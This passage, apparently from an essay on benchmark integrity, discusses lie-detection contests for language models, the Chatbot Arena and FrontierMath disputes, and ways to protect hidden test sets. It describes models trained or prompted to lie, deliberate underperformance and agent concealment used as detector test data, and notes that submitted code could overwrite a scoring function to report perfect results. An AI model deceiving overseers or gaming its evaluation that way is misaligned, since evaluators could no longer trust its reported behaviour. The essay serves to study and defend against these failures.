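| Baseline linear probe (white-box) | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.859 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 |

The baseline judge nearly solved Iris but did little better than guessing on Notus. Iris therefore left black-box entrants almost no room to improve, and about 98 percent of EleutherAI's gain over the judge came from Notus. The running leaderboard averaged the two datasets, but most of the differences between strong entries came from Notus.

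Access to the suspect model's internals added little. EleutherAI's white-box entry averaged 0.945 and its black-box entry averaged 0.926. The white-box method was mostly the black-box method with a few extra signals.

For the first three weeks, the organisers had ranked entries by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the detector's threshold. On Iris with Qwen, another baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500, the score it would get by giving every transcript the same label. Changing the measure in the last week therefore changed which detectors looked good, as the flopscope updates did for estimators.

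### A disqualified leader and a last-day overtaking

In the first week, a team called yy had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on the black-box leaderboard, far ahead of EleutherAI's 0.71 and better than every white-box entry. The organisers later disqualified the entry because it used a stronger judge than the rules allowed. By then, EleutherAI had decided to focus on black-box methods because of the score. A final set keeps an invalid entry's leaderboard score out of the ranking, but it can't undo the score's effect on other teams.

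EleutherAI led the white-box leaderboard for about 30 of the contest's 31 days, not counting disqualified entries. On the last day, SAIN overtook it on both leaderboards after a rapid series of small improvements. SAIN finished with an AUROC of about 0.97 on the white-box leaderboard and 0.95 on the black-box one.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain SAIN's lead of about 0.025. Each detector labelled 400 transcripts for each combination of model and dataset. If half were lies, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.011, which falls to about 0.005 for the average of six such scores. But a team that submits many variations in a day can also raise its score by fitting Iris and Notus more closely, and scores on Iris and Notus can't show how much of the lead came from that.

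Scores on the hidden final set could show whether SAIN's lead held. The organisers planned an awards event for August 25, and EleutherAI expected them to announce the final placings soon after the contest, but no final ranking appears to be public.

The main prizes depended on the final set, which rewards methods that generalise, but the organisers also paid weekly prizes for the top places on the running leaderboard. A team could win those weekly prizes by tuning to Iris and Notus. The reassuring Kaggle results of Roelofs and colleagues apply less well to a contest that also pays for places on its running leaderboard.

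### EleutherAI's own test battery

EleutherAI found that two entries near the top of the leaderboard could differ by a few thousandths in AUROC yet behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. It therefore stopped relying on the leaderboard to choose between its methods and assembled a set of tests called the gauntlet, with 6,168 transcripts from 28 sources. The transcripts included examples of false facts, denials of knowledge, secrets, deliberate underperformance and concealment by models acting as agents.

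The gauntlet was especially useful for testing linear probes. During the contest, EleutherAI trained more than ten probe variants, mostly on examples from the organisers. They often did well on those examples but fell to chance on the leaderboard. After the contest, the team ran five fixed probes on the gauntlet. Each worked very well on some datasets but did significantly worse than chance on at least one other, scoring honest replies higher than lies. A probe can apparently pick up a signal that indicates lying in one setting but honesty in another.

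Judges can fail on new kinds of lies for a different reason. EleutherAI asked Gemma several hundred trivia questions five times each, then kept 60 that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that Gemma always got wrong. EleutherAI paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. This reply is a lie only for the 60 questions that Gemma could answer.

Three judge models reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, although nothing in the reply distinguishes the lies. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer each question did better, at about 0.82. The judges seem to have used their own ability to answer a question to predict whether Gemma could, which works because language models are trained on much of the same text. When the denial was about the model itself and there was no factual answer to look up, the judges did no better than chance.

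A judge that works this way could do well on any number of new trivia questions. Only a final set with other kinds of lies would expose the weakness.

### What a fall in score can mean

In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, the public and final networks come from the same random process, so an entry that wasn't tuned to the public networks should score about the same on both. If an entry scores worse on the final networks by more than sampling error can explain, the likely cause is tuning to the public ones rather than harder final networks.

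However, the result applies only to networks of that shape. jamesrahenry compared a simple estimator that works from the weights with plain sampling, using equal compute, on networks of five widths and seven depths. At Phase 1's dimensions, the two were about equally accurate. Sampling was more accurate at a width of 64 and 24 layers, but at a width of 1,024 the weight-based estimator was still at least as accurate as sampling at 48 layers. The best Phase 1 entries mostly used sampling, and the organisers chose wider, shallower networks for Phase 2 partly to make weight-based methods more competitive. A final set of more Phase 1 networks would have confirmed the Phase 1 ranking but would not have shown how much it depended on the networks' dimensions.

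Aletheia's Quest aims for a broader result. Its rules rank detectors by their average AUROC across all the held-out test datasets and tell entrants to expect different lying scenarios and models. A detector that does well on such a set has shown more than one that does well on new transcripts like those in Iris. But a fall in score could have several causes:

- The team tuned its detector to Iris and Notus.
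- The new lies are harder for every detector.
- The detector relies on a signal that is missing or reversed in the new setting.
- Some of the new labels are wrong.

The baseline judge's average AUROC is about 0.96 on Iris and 0.56 on Notus, although the judge is fixed and no entrant tuned it to either. Someone who saw only those two scores could easily mistake the difference for severe overfitting.

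Labels can be wrong because researchers have to infer what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many models trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. If training changed a model's belief, the test penalizes a detector for correctly calling the model's statement honest. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose beliefs they had checked more carefully, and every detector that used activations or output probabilities still did much worse on them than on models prompted to lie. Faulty labels therefore don't explain all such failures. The one detector that still did well used the models' written reasoning, and it had an advantage because the team had used the same reasoning to check the beliefs.

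An organiser could separate some of these causes by including both kinds of data in the final set. Suppose a detector scores 0.95 on the validation sets, 0.92 on new transcripts from the same sources and 0.75 on new kinds of lies. Tuning accounts for roughly 0.03 of the fall, and the change of material accounts for the other 0.17. An untuned baseline's scores on the same data would give only a rough indication of whether the new lies are harder in general, because the same change can affect methods differently. Between Iris and Notus, the baseline judge lost 0.41 while EleutherAI's black-box detector lost 0.08.

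The White-Box Estimation Challenge could include both kinds with little extra work by adding networks of other widths and depths and reporting scores on them separately. For lie detection, each new kind of lie requires new conversations and a new check of what the model believes.

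## Who should hold the hidden data

Anyone can check a score on a public test set by recalculating it, but only the holder can do this for a hidden one. Entrants and readers therefore have to take five things on trust, and they can ask the holder about each one.

| What outsiders take on trust | Questions for the holder |
|---|---|
| The data stay secret | Who has seen the items or answers, and do any of them work with an entrant? |
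| All entrants get the same treatment | Do they all have the same data, number of attempts and feedback? |
| The holder's own entries get no advantage | Who scores them, and could the people who built them open the hidden data? |
| The holder corrects errors | Is there a public record of corrections, with new scores for old entries? |
| The server keeps running | Who pays for it, and who takes over the data if they stop? |

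### Organisers who also enter

A benchmark's authors know its data and code best, so they can usually fix errors fastest. They are also experts in the methods it ranks, so they are likely to enter it themselves.

In the BlackboxNLP contest, two of the eight organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, also belonged to the team behind one of the strongest entries. At least three of that team's seven members, including Arad, had helped to create MIB. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team chose its settings on MIB's public validation sets, and all the scores in the paper come from public data.

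Nothing suggests that the team used the private items. But under BlackboxNLP's rules, the organisers scored every entry on the private set. The rules, the team's paper and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* don't describe any separation of roles, so readers can't tell which organisers could open the private set or whether Arad and Belinkov took part in the scoring.

The field is so small that banning organisers from entering would exclude valuable entrants. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Adam Belfki, whom Cadenza Labs lists as organisers of Aletheia's Quest, also co-authored MIB. Gabriele Sarti, another listed organiser, helped organise the BlackboxNLP contest. A milder rule would name one or two people to keep the private data and bar only them from entering or advising a team. Organisers' entries could also appear on the leaderboard without a rank.

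Having one party score all the entries is still valuable, because scores from different set-ups may not be comparable. On indirect objects with Gemma, Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 5.45 for their method on the public test set, while the organisers' table gives 3.01 on the private one. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in how the two groups ran the methods or calculated the scores, rather than from overfitting. Their scores differ about as much on the public set alone, where the team measured 5.62 for a standard baseline and the MIB paper reports 3.20 for what seems to be the same method.

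A workshop brings deadlines, written rules and a published report. It isn't necessarily more independent than the benchmark's authors, since at least two BlackboxNLP organisers, Arad and Aaron Mueller, had also built MIB. Workshop committees also tend to change each year, but a leaderboard that stays open needs someone to maintain it.

MIB also does poorly on the question about corrections, because entrants can't tell which scores the unexplained "Fix for ARC submissions" affected, if any.

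### Commercial platforms and the Chatbot Arena dispute

A company such as Kaggle or AIcrowd can host a contest with data that someone else made. It has staff to keep the servers running and usually doesn't enter the contest itself. But its owners and customers may have a stake in the results. For example, Google owns Kaggle and would have a stake in any ranking of commercial language models that Kaggle hosted.

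The best-documented dispute about a host's fairness concerns Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a site that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators, then called LMArena, convert the votes into ratings like those in chess. Arena has no fixed hidden test set because visitors keep writing new prompts, but companies still rely on the operators to treat them equally.

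*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena's operators let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model, see the ratings in private and publish only the best. In about 5,800 comparisons collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

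Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. To measure the effect of private testing, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, without telling the operators. One copy got a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097.

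LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this:

- Its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any company could test as many versions as the system had room for.
- Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.
- The margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the different ratings were ordinary noise.
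- A simulated gain of more than 100 points depended on a spread between versions that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

The objection to the simulation is fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

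The overlapping margins are a weaker defence, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this kind of noise. The margins for the identical copies were roughly 21 points either way. If 27 equally good versions had margins that wide, the best rating among them would typically be about 21 points too high. LMArena's lower figure is plausible for ratings made more precise by more votes.

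New votes remove the excess, but slowly if the old votes still count. A version that was 20 points too high after 2,000 votes would still be about 10 points too high after another 2,000. Some of the gain from private testing may also be real, because one version may suit Arena's visitors better than the others. A company that tested only one version could not learn which of its versions visitors preferred.

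Companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts, while 83 open-weight models shared 30 percent. When the researchers made Arena data 70 percent of a model's training mix, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts, with a language model judging the answers. The experiment shows that such data helps on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how much the data would raise a model's rating on Arena itself.

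### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every rating, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions each company could test privately at a time, for example to three. The operators adopted neither proposal. Under Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, companies may still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing.

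The policy does deal with some of the consequences. If a company tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the rating as preliminary until it collects enough new votes. Once tests of a public model begin, nobody can stop them, and Arena publishes the result. A company that wants a rating shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

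Arena has also become more open about which models it removes. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models hardly appeared in comparisons any more, but the operators listed only 47 as retired. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025. In the same policy, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, but the 2026 policy refers only to a fraction of the data.

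Arena's record on corrections is now better than MIB's. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models and explains changes to the scoring. In May 2026, for instance, Arena started counting votes from a new source and found that they favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had given the earlier answers in the conversation. The changelog entry describes both biases and how the operators adjusted for them.

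Funding is less of a problem than it was, but it creates a conflict of interest. Arena started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), it reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after it began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Some of its customers therefore have models on its leaderboard.

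### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A funder can be a good holder of the hidden data if it has no stake in the ranking. The FrontierMath dispute arose because the funder was also one of the companies being tested.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark the same day.

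In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules, such as not discussing the problems by email. According to the post, most people believed that only Epoch AI would have the questions and answers.

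Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. For those 50, OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

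Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the LessWrong discussion. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the funder or the funder's access to the data until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI later added that it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying for the work.

Besiroglu also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the o3 score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

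Several commenters pointed out that a company with the answers would have an advantage even if it kept a promise not to train on the problems. It could score every experimental model on them and keep the changes that raise the score, as the researcher with the lie detector did. Other companies would have to ask Epoch AI for each score. OpenAI may never have used this advantage, but outsiders had no way to check.

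The 50 withheld solutions make that kind of tuning harder but not impossible, since OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. With so few problems, a substantial advantage can also go undetected. If a model solved 25 percent of the other 250 problems and 15 percent of the 50, the ten-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points and would be only weak evidence that access had helped.

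Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. These disclosures let mathematicians refuse to contribute and readers discount a score, but they don't give other companies the same access.

A public institute would avoid this conflict if it had no models to enter and took no funding from companies that did. It would still have to disclose which of its staff and partners can see the data. Its budget could also change with the government, and it may have to hire interpretability researchers from the same small group that enters the contests.

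### Paying outside teams to build the data

For Aletheia's Quest, the organisers paid other people to make the hidden data. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a call for proposals published in March 2026, invited teams to create new collections of lies and honest replies that would be hard for existing detectors to classify. Applicants had to explain how they would check the labels.

Each accepted team received $10,000 and up to $2,000 for computing. The team then agreed on a specification with the organisers, who offered another $15,000 and co-authorship of the contest report for data that met it. Nine teams produced datasets. If all nine received the maximum, the data cost $243,000, nearly five times the $50,000 prize pool for detectors.

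The teams uploaded their work to private Hugging Face repositories and had to keep it secret until after the contest. They also had to hand over any models they had specially trained to lie. So each team knew its own data, and the organisers had access to everything.

Dividing the work limits the damage from a leak by any one team. Suppose the final set has nine equally weighted datasets, and a builder shows one to an entrant. If the entrant's AUROC on that dataset rises from 0.80 to 0.98, the average rises by only 0.02. That could still decide a close contest, since SAIN finished about 0.025 ahead of EleutherAI on the running leaderboard.

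The contest's rules allow each person to join only one team. If this rule covers the teams that built the data, a builder cannot also enter a detector, but can still help a colleague who does. The payment terms create another risk because they gave builders a reason to make their lies hard to detect, and wrong labels also make a dataset look hard. The organisers could guard against this by having one team check a sample of another's labels.

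For a benchmark like MIB, the safest affordable arrangement is probably to divide the holder's job among three parties. The authors would maintain the scoring code, a paid outside team would write new private items, and someone who doesn't submit entries to the benchmark would run the server. This would cost far less than nine datasets, because MIB's private sets are small and a program generates some of them.

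### Publishing a hash of the test set

Several technical methods reduce how much outsiders have to trust a holder, but none replaces trust completely.

| Method | What outsiders can check | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a hash in advance | The holder hasn't changed the test set | Nobody saw it early, and its labels are right |
| Secure hardware | Which scoring program ran | The chip is secure and the program has no leaks |
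| Encrypted evaluation | How the method hides each side's data from the other | The labels are right, and the reported score is true |
| Several independent holders | Whether an entry does about equally well with each of them | The holders don't collude or share a mistake |
| Releasing old test sets | The old items, labels and scores | The old set didn't leak, and the current one is as good |
| A public log of submissions | How many attempts preceded each result | The log is complete, and each name is a different team |

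A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 code. An organiser can therefore publish the code before a contest and the test set afterwards, and anyone can check that the test set matches the code.

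If the MIB organisers released an old private test set, other researchers could check the results by rescoring every circuit still available on Hugging Face, where entrants keep their circuits.

The organiser has to prevent entrants from using the code to guess the data. Suppose MIB's organisers published a separate code for each private arithmetic question. An entrant could calculate the codes for all 27,000 or so candidate questions in under a second and see which ones matched. Adding a long, secret random string to each question before calculating its code prevents this. The organisers could then reveal a few questions and their strings while keeping the others secret.

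Holders can still cheat by publishing codes for ten test sets and later revealing only the one that suits them. To rule this out, they have to announce in advance which code belongs to which contest.

If a program generates the test data, the organisers can also avoid knowing the test set before entries close. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, they could publish the hash of a secret number before the deadline. After the deadline, they would combine that number with the result of a public lottery to get the seed for the final networks. Nobody could know the networks in advance, and the organisers couldn't try several seeds to find one that favoured a particular entry. This doesn't work for questions that people have to write, though a lottery could choose which of them to use.

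### Secure hardware and encrypted evaluation

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Scoring an entry there would take these steps:

1. The organiser publishes the scoring program and its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into the protected area and signs a statement with the program's hash, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
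3. The holder and the entrant each check the signature and send their encrypted data, along with the means to decrypt it inside the protected area.
4. The program calculates the score, releases it and deletes the rest.

This could help when neither side wants to reveal anything, as when ARC Prize tests a commercial model on its semi-private puzzles. The company wouldn't see the puzzles, and ARC Prize wouldn't see the model's weights. But both would depend on the manufacturer. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas, for instance by measuring how long memory operations take.

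Encrypted evaluation uses mathematics instead of special hardware. Some forms of encryption let anyone add encrypted numbers without being able to read them. In a lie-detection contest, the holder could publish an encrypted label for each transcript, 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply. For each transcript, an entrant's computer would add the encrypted label to a running total if the entrant had predicted a lie, or 1 minus the label if the entrant had predicted honesty. The final total would be the number of correct predictions, and only the holder could decrypt it.

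In this simple version, the holder could report a false total, and an entrant could learn the answer to an item by sending back its label instead of the sum. To prevent this, both sides would have to add mathematical proofs that they had followed the procedure. Counting correct predictions this way takes little compute, but running a whole language model on encrypted data is typically thousands of times slower than normal. The method is therefore impractical for MIB, where the organisers have to run the models to score a circuit.

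The majority-vote attack requires only the scores, so secure hardware and encryption don't stop it. A holder that uses these protections still needs a submission limit or a separate final set.

### Several holders, old test sets and public logs

If three institutions each kept their own hidden test set, a leak at one of them might show up in the scores. A detector that scored 0.85 on two of the sets and 0.98 on the third would be worth investigating. The third set might be easier, so the holders would also need to compare how other detectors did on it. Alternatively, the institutions could share one test set and split the decryption key so that any two of them could open it together. That would prevent one dishonest holder from opening the stored file alone, but the people who wrote the test set could still leak its contents.

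Releasing an old test set lets outsiders find wrong labels and duplicated items. On MIB, it could also help them explain the odd CPR scores on the harder AI2 questions. But the released items can no longer serve as hidden data, and the AI2 questions would be hard to replace.

A public log would list every submission with its date, team and score, including those the team later withdrew. Readers could then estimate how much of a winning margin might come from many attempts. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing all of Arena's private ratings, which would have let readers make this estimate for Arena.

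Publishing the log while a contest is running lets entrants learn from each other's scores as well as their own. The organiser can avoid this by waiting until entries close. A log also can't show tests that the holder ran privately on its own machines, which matters most when organisers enter their own contest.

### Running entrants' code beside the hidden data

Organisers who run submitted code have to protect the scoring program as well as the test items. If the submitted code runs in the same Python process as the scoring program, it can replace the scoring function with one that always returns 100 percent, without reading any of the hidden data.

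Keeping the programs apart prevents this and protects the labels. In a lie-detection contest, one machine can run the detector on the transcripts and save a number for each. A second machine, which the detector can't reach, compares those numbers with the labels. The detector still reads the transcripts, so it also has to run without an internet connection. EleutherAI reports that Aletheia's Quest blocked internet access during scoring and stopped any detector that took more than 30 minutes on a dataset.

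BlackboxNLP's rules for MIB's featurizer track require Python scripts and instructions for installing any other software the scripts need. Installing software can run code and usually requires an internet connection. The organisers can install it on a machine without the private data, then disconnect the machine from the internet before adding the test items.

Even the circuit track carries some risk. Participants can submit circuits as JSON files, which contain only text and numbers, or as .pt files, a format used by the machine-learning library PyTorch. A .pt file can contain code that runs when someone opens it. Recent versions of PyTorch block this by default, but older versions and some settings don't. The organisers could avoid the problem by accepting only JSON.

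Publishing the submitted code afterwards lets outsiders look for cheating that the organisers missed. The rules of Aletheia's Quest make all submissions public under an open-source licence. Publication comes too late to keep the data secret, but it may deter entrants who want to keep their prize and reputation from cheating.

### When a host closes

A hidden test set is useless to other researchers once nobody runs its scoring server. Old scores remain online, but no one can add a new method to the ranking or check whether an old result was wrong. Even a popular platform can close, as CodaLab did, and someone then has to move each contest elsewhere.

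MIB's server is expensive enough to need a long-term sponsor. The 11 model-task pairings use about 9,100 private items in total, counting an item once for each model that receives it. With nine circuits per pairing, a complete entry requires about 82,000 runs, or twice that if CPR and CMD use different circuits. Llama, the largest model, accounts for more than half of these runs.

An organiser can plan for closure from the start of the benchmark. A second institution could keep an encrypted copy of the private data, with written permission to take over the scoring. If the organiser published a hash of the data, entrants could later confirm that the new host had the same test set. The organiser would also need to publish the scoring code and the exact software versions, since the same circuit may get a different score on a different set-up.

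If nobody wants to take over, the second institution could release the data after the server has been down for a fixed period, such as six months. The benchmark would lose its hidden test set, but researchers could still score new methods on the same items and check the old results.
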